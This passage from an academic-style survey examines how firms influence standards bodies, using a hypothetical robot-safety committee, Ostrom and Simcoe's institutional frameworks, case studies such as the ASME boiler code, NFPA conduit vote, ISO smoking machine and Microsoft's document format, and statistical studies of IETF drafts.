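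Simcoe describes how the founders of the USB, Bluetooth and HDMI consortia agreed on technical specifications and licensing terms among themselves before releasing anything. Other consortia write a specification privately and later take it to an accredited body for approval. Two studies he cites found this practice quite common in some technology sectors. Simcoe sees an advantage in it because a few firms with similar interests can avoid the free riding and hold-outs that slow a large committee. Those who join at the second stage are at a disadvantage because they have to judge a finished design.

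The manufacturers support their 0.5-second stopping time with a graph that they say shows faster stops crack gearboxes. They withhold the measurements as trade secrets, which no disclosure rule forbids, so members without test equipment must either trust the graph or appear unreasonable. The ISO/IEC confidentiality rules also prevent a member who doubts the graph from telling a newspaper which firms argued for the slower stop.

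Some bodies demand more disclosure about patents. According to Simcoe, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes Internet standards, requires participants to disclose specific patents unless they will license them free of charge. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, lets participants leave out the details, but those who make any disclosure must at least promise a licence on fair and reasonable terms. A body could similarly ask for safety test data. Access to the finished standard can also be limited, because many accredited bodies have traditionally funded their work by selling copies. An injured worker might therefore have to buy a copy to read the relevant clause.

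The aggregation rule is consensus. The union has persuaded its national body to object in writing that a slower stop will injure more people. The committee responds, as it must. The chair then asks whether anyone in the room wants to maintain the objection. Nobody answers, because the engineer who would have spoken is at home. The chair concludes that the opposition was not "sustained" and records a consensus. As a concession to the objectors, the group requires manufacturers to publish their stopping times. The clause now reads, "When a person presses the emergency stop, the arm shall come to rest within the time that the manufacturer states, which should not exceed 0.5 seconds." Because "should" only recommends the limit, a manufacturer could comply by stating two seconds.

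A longer definition of consensus would be of limited help. Ostrom points out that words are always simpler than what they describe, and that people have to interpret and enforce every rule they write. A stricter rule also has drawbacks. If one objection were enough to stop a standard, the union could protect the clause, but a manufacturer could just as easily block an improvement. Simcoe notes that ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC relaxed their definition of consensus from unanimity to a two-thirds majority. IEC had reported in 1991 that a standard took an average of 87 months to develop.

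Payoff rules help to explain why everyone behaved as they did. The standards body pays none of the committee's experts. The manufacturers' engineers attend on salary, while the union's engineer takes leave. The committee's dependence on labour it doesn't pay for also makes discipline awkward. If the editor's employer withdrew her, work on the standard might stop for months, so the committee has a reason to overlook a complaint about her drafting. Simcoe had difficulty finding bodies that use graduated sanctions, which begin with a small penalty and increase it for repeated offences. Bodies do have ways to encourage firms to follow a finished standard. HDMI's licensing terms, for instance, cut the fee from 15 cents a device to 5 cents for manufacturers that use its logo, but such a discount doesn't address conduct in committee.

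Nobody in this story broke a written rule, and each step has an innocent explanation, but together the steps produced a clause that requires almost nothing. Ostrom stresses that the effect of changing one rule may depend on the others in force. For example, if a charity paid the union engineer's fares, she could maintain her objection in Seoul but would still have no answer to the graph. If the manufacturers had to publish their measurements, she might find an answer and still be absent when the chair asked for objections.

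Researchers who work from documents can miss all this. Ostrom warns that participants leave many working rules unwritten and don't even think of some of them as rules, so a questionnaire will not reveal them. A researcher has to spend time on site and ask specific, unthreatening questions. That is harder in a closed committee than in a fishing village, and the researcher may have to join the committee as an expert.

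### Is a standard like a fishery?

Ostrom developed much of this approach by studying common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes. Simcoe asks whether her findings apply to shared technology. Unlike fishing, using a standard doesn't deplete it. Each new user of a plug design makes it more valuable to the others, so the most efficient group of users would include everyone. The danger is that too many people can keep others out, a problem the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg called the anti-commons.

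Patent fees are an example. Suppose manufacturers will make 100,000 devices if a standard is free, and 1,000 fewer for every dollar of licence fees per device. A single patent owner with no costs would earn the most by charging $50, which would bring in $2.5 million on 50,000 devices. If four owners held the patents instead, and each set its fee while taking the others' fees as fixed, each would charge $20. The total fee would rise to $80, output would fall to 20,000 devices, and the owners would earn only $1.6 million between them. Both the owners and the users would be worse off, because each owner ignores the revenue the other three lose when its fee reduces sales.

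Ostrom had used her field cases to identify eight principles that long-lasting institutions for managing such resources tend to share. Simcoe finds that four carry over easily to standards bodies: rules should suit local conditions, the people they affect should be able to change them, governments should leave the group free to organise itself, and the work should be divided among nested layers of organisation. He has to adapt the other four because a standards body usually wants more users, not fewer. Those four are clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, graduated sanctions and cheap ways to settle disputes.

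Punishing a firm by banning it from a compatibility standard makes the standard less useful to everybody else, whereas banning a fisher who overfishes also reduces pressure on the fish stock. A body can threaten to withdraw a standard if a patent owner refuses reasonable licences, but the threat loses its force once manufacturers have built their factories around the design.

Simcoe concludes that standards bodies largely follow the eight principles, with the possible exception of patent rules that leave unclear who may use a standard and at what price. He bases this on comparing known practices with the principles, and does not test whether bodies that follow them more closely produce better standards. He discloses paid consulting for Apple and Microsoft on related issues. Although firms can set up a rival body fairly cheaply, he sees little reason to expect competing bodies to choose rules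 that serve everyone but hurt their own participants.

The comparison is weaker for safety standards, because Simcoe writes about compatibility standards. Ostrom's principle is that most of the individuals affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Simcoe's version gives this right to "implementers", the firms that build products to the standard. That is reasonable for a plug standard, but the implementer of an emergency-stop standard is the robot manufacturer, so the right doesn't extend to the people the robot may injure. Fishers who set a quota too high lose their own future catch, even if field studies show some villagers gaining at others' expense, while a manufacturer that sets the stopping time too high keeps the savings. A body could therefore meet all eight of Simcoe's adapted principles and still publish the two-second clause.

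### The missing account of power

Several scholars have criticised Ostrom's framework for its limited treatment of power. Floriane Clement (2010) argued that a study of rules must also explain the politico-economic context in which people make them and the discourses, or ways of talking about a problem, that make some rules seem natural. She proposed adding both to the framework. Prakash Kashwan (2016) sought to include power in the account of individual behaviour from which institutional analysis starts. Writing about environmental governance with many centres of authority, Tiffany Morrison and colleagues (2019) distinguished three kinds of power: power by design, which comes from formal authority; pragmatic power, which people exercise when they put rules into practice; and the power to frame the problem.

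The robot clause shows what the criticism adds. The seven kinds of rule can account for both the proposer's right to nominate a project leader, which is power by design, and the editor's change of a single verb, which is pragmatic power. They account less well for the committee's shift to treating the stopping time as a question about gearboxes instead of hands, because no rule required that shift. They also don't explain why a national body in a country that exports many robots might hesitate to appoint a critic of the country's largest manufacturer.

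Ostrom gives some attention to power. She mentions domination in her description of action situations, asks what resources each actor brings, and includes accountability and redistribution to the poor among her criteria for judging results. An investigator who asks all of her questions will find much of what the critics care about. Their complaint is still fair, because listing a firm's resources does not explain how it turns market share into authority over a draft. The proposed repairs carry the risk that investigators will count every result favourable to a large firm as a sign of its power, repeating the mistake Carpenter warned against of treating success as proof of capture. To avoid this, an investigator would need to say in advance what effects power should have, for example which comments the committee would reject from a small firm but accept from a large one.

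### Formal defences

Standards bodies have their own written rules against dominance. ANSI defines dominance broadly, covering individuals and organisations as well as interest categories, and leadership or influence as well as numbers. The test is whether superior leverage, strength or representation has excluded "fair and equitable consideration of other viewpoints". In principle this would apply to a manufacturer that held a single seat but supplied the editor, the draft and the only test data, although a committee accused of dominance can defend itself by showing that it replied to every comment.

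ANSI's limit of one-third per category on safety committees is easier to check, but it works only if the categories match the real division of interests. A committee of twelve might have four producers, four users and four general-interest members, with the union holding one of the general-interest seats. The users are factory owners, who may prefer a cheaper machine that stops more slowly. If they side with the producers, the two groups have the eight votes needed for a two-thirds majority, although neither exceeds its limit.

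Another defence is to give votes to organisations instead of individuals. The IEEE runs some projects on an individual basis, in which each qualified participant has a vote, and others on an entity basis, in which each company or other organisation has one. Suppose a group has forty engineers, twelve from one firm and two from each of fourteen others. If they vote as individuals and approval takes 75%, the largest firm can block any proposal, because the other twenty-eight engineers make up only 70% of the group. If they vote by company, that firm has one vote in fifteen. It then gains no votes by filling the meeting with its own people, a tactic called vote packing. However, allied consultancies can still vote separately, an academic who represents no organisation has no vote, and company voting doesn't affect who writes the draft.

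Many bodies also use a separate procedure to change their own rules, so that members cannot rewrite them in the middle of a dispute. At ANSI, anyone with an interest may propose a change to the requirements for American National Standards. The Executive Standards Council reviews the proposal, invites public comment, answers the comments in writing and votes. The Executive Committee of ANSI's board then makes the final decision, and approved changes appear in the next January edition. The delay and the second approval make a sudden change harder. But a union that cannot afford to track work on one robot standard is unlikely to track procedural amendments, which may affect hundreds of standards in ways that are harder to see. In other bodies, the same firms vote on both the standards and the rules. Simcoe reports that a rules committee usually proposes changes to patent policy and the voting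 members approve them.

European law goes further for standards that the Commission has requested. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) reserves three kinds of decision for representatives of the national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request;
- whether to accept the new projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

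The Commission may request standards only from organisations that comply. According to the preamble, the European bodies' growing cooperation with international stakeholders is welcome, but decisions on requested standards must take account of the Union's interests and values and the public interest. National bodies from outside the European Economic Area may still take part, but they cannot block a decision that the bodies inside it support. CEN and CENELEC (2023) apply the restriction to all decisions on requested standards launched since 10 July 2023. The change is greater for ETSI, the European telecommunications body, because its members include companies that vote directly, while the members of CEN and CENELEC were already national bodies.

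The European Union made few changes to the earlier stages. The three reserved decisions do not include drafting, and the preamble says that the wider group of stakeholders should keep its important role in preparing standards. The restriction does not cover standards that the Commission never requested. It also depends on the national bodies being independent, but they have industrial members of their own, and a multinational with subsidiaries in ten countries may be able to take part in ten of them. If the Commission had requested the robot standard, the national bodies would cast the final votes on the stopping time, but they would still be voting on text that the manufacturers' engineers had written.

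## Court records and internal documents: cases where the influence can be traced

The robot committee in the last section was hypothetical. Real committees seldom leave a record of how a firm used their rules, but lawsuits, company archives and leaked emails have revealed what happened inside a few of them. This section describes six such cases and notes how far each meets Carpenter and Moss's three requirements: a model of the public interest, a shift away from it, and effective action and intent by the industry.

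### A question about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by 1982. Anyone could write to ask ASME what a paragraph of the code meant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a full-time secretary passed these questions to the chairman of the subcommittee responsible. The chairman could answer alone as long as he treated the answer as "unofficial".

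One paragraph required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, since a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller, whose device used a float, had dominated the market for decades. In the mid-1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling a device with a fixed probe. It waited briefly before cutting the fuel, because boiling water surges and often dips below the probe for a moment. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

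John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee for heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. The group decided to ask ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped word the letter so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. The committee secretary sent the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply, and the secretary signed that reply on ASME's stationery without checking it.

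The official interpretation of the code changed, but its text did not. Hardin's reply warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. The appeal court later found this reasoning flawed, because a probe with a time delay can still cut the fuel in time if it is mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to tell customers that the Hydrolevel device failed the code. Hydrolevel learned of this months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 the committee conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning about them that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME held its own inquiry in 1974, did not discover James's part in the letter and cleared everyone. James disclosed it himself the next year, when he testified before a Senate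 subcommittee. Before its lawsuit came to trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage.

This case comes close to passing the whole test. The code supplies a model of the public interest by stating how low the water may fall, and Hardin's reading departed from it. Testimony established what the two men did and why. It is still unclear whether this was capture or a single bad decision, which Carpenter and Moss do not count as capture. In a November 1973 McDonnell & Miller memo, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted, an executive who wanted the company to keep James praised his success in persuading code-writing committees to "legislate" to the company's advantage. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share above 70%. So the company, at least, saw James's work on the codes as a regular practice. But the executive was defending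 a colleague's job and had reason to exaggerate, and a company with a good float could win 70% of the market without help from a committee.

### Two hundred and thirty recruits

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises its National Electrical Code every three years, and many states and cities adopt it as law with little or no change. The Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) describes the procedure as it stood in 1980. A panel of experts considered each proposal, and no single interest could hold more than a third of the panel's seats. If the panel approved, the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of those present could overrule the panel. Anyone who had been a member for thirty days could vote at the meeting, and the one-third limit did not apply.

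Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. It said its conduit cost less to install than steel and was less likely to cause short circuits. The panel first rejected plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after further investigation and field demonstrations. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies, and they agreed to bring as many voters as possible to the annual meeting in Boston.

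The steel companies brought 230 recruits to the meeting. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. Fees and expenses came to more than $100,000, which the Second Circuit attributes to Allied and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) attributes to the steel interests together. Allied seated its recruits according to a chart, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. None of them spoke against the proposal. Members voted 394 to 390 to send it back to the panel, so the steel companies would have lost with five fewer recruits. Allied then kept its voters in their seats until two in the morning, when the members approved the rest of the code.

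Carlon had been careless about the rules. Its organiser believed until mid-April that they did not allow a motion from the floor to return the proposal. By the time he learned otherwise, the thirty-day deadline for new members had passed. Carlon appealed, but the NFPA's board found that the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them.

As a result, the 1981 edition left out plastic conduit. The 1984 edition allowed it in buildings with fewer than three storeys and the 1987 edition in all buildings. A jury put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the court would triple under American antitrust law. Some builders presumably also paid for steel when they would have preferred plastic.

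Allied's main defence relied on a 1961 decision known as *Noerr*, which protects companies that campaign together for a law, even if they aim to hurt competitors. Allied argued that influencing the NFPA was a way of petitioning legislatures, since they copied its code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. No government had given the NFPA official authority, and some of its voting members had a financial interest in restraining trade. Allied had also supplied decision-makers instead of just trying to persuade independent ones. Obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied, because the rules had no safeguard against this kind of bias. The company could still lobby governments directly and argue its scientific case before the association. Justice White, in dissent, thought Allied's claim to immunity was even stronger than the one in *Noerr*.

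Few cases show cause and effect so exactly. Allied admitted at trial that it had agreed with the other steel companies to oppose the proposal and that it had a commercial interest in doing so. The proposal failed by four votes. It is unclear from the record whether that outcome served the public interest. There was a scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The expert panel's approval is evidence against that belief but does not refute it. The jury could find that Allied had subverted the process without deciding whether the resulting standard was worse.

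### The smoking machine

Laboratories measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine that puffs in a fixed way. One of ISO's ordinary technical committees prepares the method, and ISO publishes it. No rule bars tobacco company employees from serving as experts for national standards bodies or from contributing through an outside organisation in liaison with the committee.

In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach (2001) searched documents that American lawsuits, including Minnesota's case against the industry, had forced tobacco companies to release. They found that the companies worked through CORESTA, their cooperative centre for tobacco research, which played a major part in producing the scientific evidence and proposing the methods that ISO later adopted. The ISO committee therefore got its facts largely from the industry whose products it was measuring, a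 situation Berman calls information capture.

The argument over the result concerns a few settings. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives both the traditional ISO regime and a more intense one that ISO published in 2018:

| Setting | Traditional regime | Intense regime |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Length of a puff | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
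| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes in the filter | Open | Fully blocked |

The traditional machine draws 210 ml of smoke in six minutes, and the intense one draws 660 ml. The holes let in air that dilutes the smoke, but smokers often cover them with their fingers and lips, and people who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to puff harder to get their usual nicotine. A brand could therefore score very low on the machine but deliver far more to the smoker.

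The people harmed were smokers who took the low tar numbers as a sign of safety and switched brands instead of quitting. In 2006 a US federal court found that the major American cigarette companies had known for decades that smokers of low-tar brands compensated by inhaling more smoke, but had still marketed those brands as less harmful.

An episode from the early 1980s helps explain why nobody inside the industry corrected the method. Competitors of Brown & Williamson complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the testing machine understated the tar smokers got from the company's Barclay cigarette, because smokers' lips crushed the air channels in its filter and the machine did not. The commission agreed. The competitors had good reason to expose a trick that only one company was using, but no such reason to challenge the standard puff, which made all their own low-tar brands look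 lower in tar than they were.

Baker, a scientist at British American Tobacco, accuses Bialous and Yach in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* of building their argument on a few highly selective quotations from internal memos. The objection still deserves an answer, because a researcher with millions of pages to search can find a damaging sentence about almost anything. The Federal Trade Commission had also used the same 35 ml puff since 1967, so ISO might have chosen it without prompting from the companies. The documents are good evidence that the companies acted and had a motive, but much weaker evidence that they caused the original choice of settings. The better claim is that the industry's control of the evidence helped those settings last so long after their failings were known.

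### Exposure limits on a company's word

A threshold limit value is the concentration of a substance in workplace air that a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) judges nearly all workers can be exposed to day after day without harm. Despite its name, the ACGIH is a private association. Only hygienists from government and universities could vote on the committee, and company employees could serve only as consultants. The limits were advisory, but in 1971 the new federal safety agency made the association's 1968 list the basis of legal limits for some 400 substances.

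Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, traced the evidence behind the limits through the committee's published documentation. Unpublished communications from companies had been important for 104 substances and were the only support cited for 15 of these. When Castleman and Ziem asked for copies, they mostly failed to get them. They also found that since 1970 the committee had given nonvoting consultants from Dow and DuPont the main responsibility for limits on chemicals their employers made, including deciding what the voting members would read.

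The count of 104 shows how much the committee depended on industry, but not that its limits were too high. An unpublished letter may be accurate, and a manufacturer often has the only measurements of what its workers breathe, so refusing to look at them would make the limits worse. The best evidence that the limits were too high came two years later, when the hygienists S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport compared each limit with the human studies the committee had cited. In most of the studies where exposure was at or below the limit, workers had shown ill effects. The limits matched the concentrations usually found in factories much better than they matched the levels at which people fell ill. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had been recording what industry could achieve.

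The workers could not check the grounds on which an expert committee had called the air they breathed safe. No one knows how many became ill as a result.

The ACGIH has long replied that its limits are guidance for trained hygienists and should not be used as legal standards or as a fine line between safe and dangerous air. Two veteran hygienists, Herbert Stokinger and Hervey Elkins, answered the critics in the same journal in 1988, and the association published operating guidelines for the committee the following year. But Castleman (1994), in *ACGIH*, found that the association had removed citations to the companies' unpublished communications from the new edition of the documentation. He complained that the public still had to rely on the consciences of committee members who had opposed stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. Removing the citations did not undo any influence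 the communications had on the limits, but it made that influence harder to trace.

This case has the clearest public-interest standard of the six, because the committee's definition of a limit is a claim about health that others can test. Roach and Rappaport supply evidence of the shift, but evidence of intent is missing. Hygienists who believed that a limit had to be achievable could have produced the same pattern without any company misleading them.

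### Four seats for the home builders

The International Code Council (ICC) writes model building codes that most US states and many cities use. Anyone could propose a change, and a committee heard the arguments and voted. Government officials, mostly from cities and counties, made the final decision, but they needed a two-thirds majority to adopt a proposal the committee had rejected.

In October 2019 Christopher Flavelle of the *New York Times* revealed an undisclosed 2002 agreement between the ICC and the National Association of Home Builders. It guaranteed the builders four of the eleven seats on each of two committees that considered rules for houses, including energy rules. ANSI traditionally allows a whole category of members no more than one-third of the seats on a safety committee, and here a single trade association held slightly more than that.

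The method applied to the twelve-member committee in the section on theory can also estimate how much influence four seats give the builders on this eleven-member committee. If everyone votes, a majority decides and the builders vote together, they determine the outcome whenever between two and five of the other seven members vote yes. That is true of 112 of the 128 ways those seven can vote, or 88%. The figure rests on the same coin-toss assumption as before, so it measures the builders' potential influence rather than their actual influence.

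The US Department of Energy estimated that the 2015 edition of the energy code cut the energy costs of new homes by only about 1%, and the 2018 edition by about 2%. The seats cannot be the whole explanation for these small savings, because the 2012 edition saved far more, a decade after the parties signed the agreement. The later figures look like the effect of a blocking vote, and critics read them that way, but perhaps the cheap improvements had run out, or the builders fought harder once the 2012 rules had raised their costs.

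City and county representatives took part in unusual numbers in the final vote on the 2021 edition of the energy code, and adopted many efficiency measures that would save about 9% of a new home's energy costs. The builders' association challenged the voting and lost its appeal. In March 2021 the ICC's board nevertheless moved the final decision on the energy code from government officials to a committee of mixed interests, in which officials have a third of the seats, more than any other group. The home builders welcomed the change, while many cities and environmental groups opposed it.

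The ICC defended the new procedure as the normal one for a standard and said it would give more kinds of expertise a say. The first edition written under it, in 2024, still brought a saving of around 7%, which suggests that builders do not control the code. But after appeals led by gas and building interests, the board moved several requirements, such as wiring new homes for electric appliances, into optional appendices.

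A weak energy code mainly harms the people who later live in the houses and pay the bills, along with anyone affected by the extra emissions. The builders answer that strict rules raise house prices and shut some buyers out. People weigh these harms differently, so the public interest is harder to agree on here than in the other five cases. The association's actions and aims are not in doubt, since it lobbied openly for less costly rules and kept only the seats secret.

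### Microsoft's document format

In 2006 ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument, a file format for office software that IBM and others supported. Some governments wanted to store their records in standard formats, which threatened Microsoft's dominant Office programs. Microsoft took its own format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, an industry consortium that had the right to put its standards on a fast track. A fast-tracked text skips the usual stages of committee drafting and goes straight to the national bodies for a vote. The national bodies had five months to consider about 6,000 pages. Approval still required two-thirds of participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

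Each national body had its own way of deciding. In Sweden, any company could pay a fee to join the relevant working group and vote immediately. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined shortly before the August 2007 meeting, and the group voted yes by 25 to 6, with three abstentions. An email then came to light in which a Microsoft employee had suggested that partners join and vote yes, and had offered them marketing support in return. Microsoft acknowledged the email, called it one employee's mistake and said it had withdrawn the offer.

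The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one participant had broken its rules by voting more than once. Twenty companies had also joined at the last minute, but this did not break the rules. With no time left for a second vote, Sweden abstained.

The international ballot closed in September and missed both thresholds. Only 17 of 32 participating members (53%) voted in favour, far short of the required two-thirds, and 18 of 69 votes (26%) were against, just over the limit of a quarter. A yes from Sweden would not have changed the result, since 18 of 33 participating members would have been in favour and 18 of 70 votes against, which still misses both thresholds.

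Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with about a thousand proposed responses to the national bodies' comments. They did not have time to discuss most of the responses, so they settled the rest in a single written vote. National bodies then had a month to change their votes, and enough did to approve the format, with 24 of 32 participating members in favour and 10 of 71 votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

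Supporters of OpenDocument lost the advantage of having the only international standard, and governments that wanted a single format got two. But the standards process also forced Microsoft to document a format that most offices already used, and the comments led to substantive corrections. One correction separated a clean "strict" version from a "transitional" one that preserved old quirks. Office 2010 could save files only in the transitional version, which suggests that this correction had limited practical effect at first.

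The evidence of Microsoft's actions is good for Sweden but thin for most of the other countries. IBM was active too, campaigning against the format in many of the same national bodies. A hard-fought vote between two large companies may be weak evidence of what users needed, and the Swedish email cannot explain why other countries changed their positions in 2008.

### Which of them broke the rules

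| Case | Breach of the body's own rules | Weakest part of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | None that the courts identified | Whether one reading amounts to a lasting shift |
| Plastic conduit | None, according to the board and the jury | The public interest |
| Smoking machine | None alleged | Whether the companies caused the choice of settings |
| Exposure limits | None established | Intent |
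| Home builders | None: the body itself had agreed to the seats | The public interest |
| Document format | One duplicate vote in Sweden | The public interest, and the cause of the later votes |

The only proven breach in the table, duplicate voting in Sweden, is also the least important event in it. Without it, the institute would have had no obvious rule for annulling the result, though the recruitment would have been the same. In the boiler case, the procedure allowed a chairman to answer an inquiry by himself, and ASME's officials had not foreseen that he might also have written the inquiry. An auditor who checked only for compliance with written procedure would have passed almost everything described here.

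The firms also got around the rules at different stages. Microsoft's partners and Allied used votes. McDonnell & Miller did not need a vote because it could supply the interpretation, and the tobacco companies did not need one because they could supply the data. A limit on the votes that any one interest may hold would have stopped Allied at the annual meeting, but it would not have reduced the tobacco companies' influence over the smoking-machine test.

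### What antitrust law can reach

The boiler case made standards bodies themselves liable for such abuses. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders had good reason to think he spoke for the society. It did so despite ASME's argument that it had neither approved Hardin's conduct nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that if a body were liable only for what it knowingly approved, it would have an incentive to avoid learning what its committees did.

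Justice Powell, dissenting, feared that ASME might stop answering questions. It received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment of about $7.5 million, although the appeal court had ordered a fresh calculation. The two companies that stood to gain from the fraud had settled for $725,000 and $75,000. ASME kept answering, and it began to publish the inquiries with its replies so that a company could see what ASME had told customers about its product. In 2004 Congress partly addressed Powell's concern with a law that lets standards bodies avoid treble damages if they register their activities, but the protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

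Together, the boiler and conduit cases give excluded competitors in the United States a serious legal remedy. A firm can be held liable even if it followed all of the body's rules, and the body can be held liable even if its leaders were unaware of the misconduct. However, courts usually weigh a standard's benefits to competition against its harms, and the majority in the boiler case left room for good-faith interpretations of a code when health or safety reasonably supports them.

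Antitrust suits are of little use to anyone except competitors. Antitrust law protects competition, and Hydrolevel and Carlon could each point to lost sales. A worker whose health was damaged by breathing solvent at the official limit has no such loss to claim. If every manufacturer on a committee benefits equally from a lax rule, there may be no excluded rival to bring a case. The law therefore does more to restrain standards that keep products out than to restrain corrosive capture, in which an industry agrees to weak standards for itself.

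### What reaches the courts

Internal documents are the best available evidence of what a firm did and what it wanted. Counting committee seats could not have revealed that Hardin answered his own letter, and comparing drafts would not have uncovered the steel companies' seating plan. The documents are weaker evidence of effects, because executives overstate their achievements to their superiors, lawyers and researchers pick out the most damaging passages, and a memo about a plan does not show that the plan worked.

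These cases also cannot show how common such conduct is, because they came to light largely by accident. ASME's own investigation missed the truth, which emerged only because a Senate subcommittee questioned James. The tobacco papers became public through lawsuits about disease and deception, not about ISO, and the Swedish case came to light through a leaked email.

Suppose outsiders have exposed five captured standards among 10,000. There could be 100 captured standards, of which 5% were exposed, or 1,000, of which 0.5% were exposed. The court papers from the five cases would look the same either way, so they can't show which total is right.

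The exposed cases are also unlikely to be typical. A rival that has lost profits and has a lawyer is more likely to sue than a scattered group of workers or smokers, so court records probably overrepresent disputes between competitors. They also overrepresent clumsy attempts at influence, because a company that brings 155 people to a meeting leaves a paper trail, while one whose rivals give way at once, as in Myatt's model, has no need to write anything down. Cases missing from the record could equally be innocent. Nobody has gone back through the thousands of other inquiries that ASME answered each year, and most of the answers may have been sound.

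## Statistics and surveys: who takes part, who leads and whose proposals win

Court papers cover only the cases that somebody exposed, but researchers can count every proposal a committee received, or every chair it appointed, and find out whether large firms win more often than small ones. Finding out why is much harder. Most of these studies concern the Internet and mobile phones, where standards bodies keep unusually full records, so the evidence covers compatibility standards far better than safety standards.

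### Sixty proposals out of a hundred

Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first such studies in 1990. According to Chiao and colleagues, the study examined eleven choices that standards bodies had made between rival technologies. Leiponen's *Clubs and Standards* (2005) reports that a technology was more likely to win if larger firms sponsored it and if its sponsors submitted more technical contributions. The market power of buyers also mattered, but technical superiority and the number of existing users had no significant effect. Leiponen takes the study as evidence that standard-setting is a political process that large firms with market power tend to dominate.

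Eleven choices are too few to show that quality is irrelevant. The better technology would have to win at least ten of the eleven contests for the result to differ significantly from a coin toss at the usual 5% level. If it really wins 70% of contests, the chance of that is only 11%, so a study of this size would usually miss even a strong preference for quality. The effect of firm size did reach significance, but small studies that find significant effects tend to overstate them.

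A bigger sample would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a high success rate has several possible explanations. Suppose a committee on industrial robots receives 100 proposals from a large manufacturer and accepts 60. It receives 100 from small firms and accepts 30. Of the small firms' proposals, 20 are technically sound and 80 are weak, and the committee accepts 70% of the sound ones (14) and 20% of the weak ones (16). The large firm could have reached 60 in any of these ways:

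| Explanation | What the large firm submits | Sound proposals accepted | Weak proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better proposals | 80 sound, 20 weak | 56 | 4 |
| Self-selection | 80 sound, 20 weak, after dropping 300 weak ideas | 56 | 4 |
| Favouritism | 20 sound, 80 weak | 20 | 40 |

If the large firm has better engineers, the committee can apply the same acceptance rates for sound and weak proposals to every firm and still accept the large firm's proposals twice as often. Under self-selection, its engineers are no better. One in five of their 400 ideas is sound, the same share as at the small firms, but they find out in advance which ideas will fail and hold most of those back. The committee treats the large firm differently only under favouritism, when it accepts half of the firm's weak proposals. Someone who knew only the two success rates could not tell these cases apart.

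Capture, in the sense used here, requires harm to the public interest and effective intent by the firm, as well as favouritism. Equal success rates would not rule it out, because small firms that expect to lose may submit nothing. Theory doesn't settle which explanation is most likely. Spulber, for instance, models voting in standards bodies and finds that members choose the efficient standard by majority rule when firms within the same industry group disagree.

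### Suits and beards

Researchers can learn more by finding a comparison group in which nobody has a reason to use power. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) does this for the IETF, the Internet standards body. Simcoe wanted to know why the IETF became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as businesses moved into what had been a largely academic network.

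Anyone can post a draft to an IETF working group. The group discusses it by email and at meetings three times a year, its authors revise it, and the group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus". A steering group then reviews the draft before publication. Some drafts become standards, while others become "nonstandards", which offer advice or describe experiments. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both. But firms have little reason to fight over nonstandards, because nobody has to follow them.

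Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days, and nonstandards took 595. These times grew by about 49 days a year for standards and 31 for nonstandards. If nonstandards are a sound comparison, more than three-fifths of the slowdown for standards would have happened without any fight over standards.

To find out whether commerce explained the rest, he needed a measure of how commercial each group was. He looked at the email domains on its mailing list in the year before each draft appeared, and calculated the percentage that ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The average was 73%. He then estimated an equation which, without its control variables, is

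days = constant + α × S + β × C + τ × (C × S).

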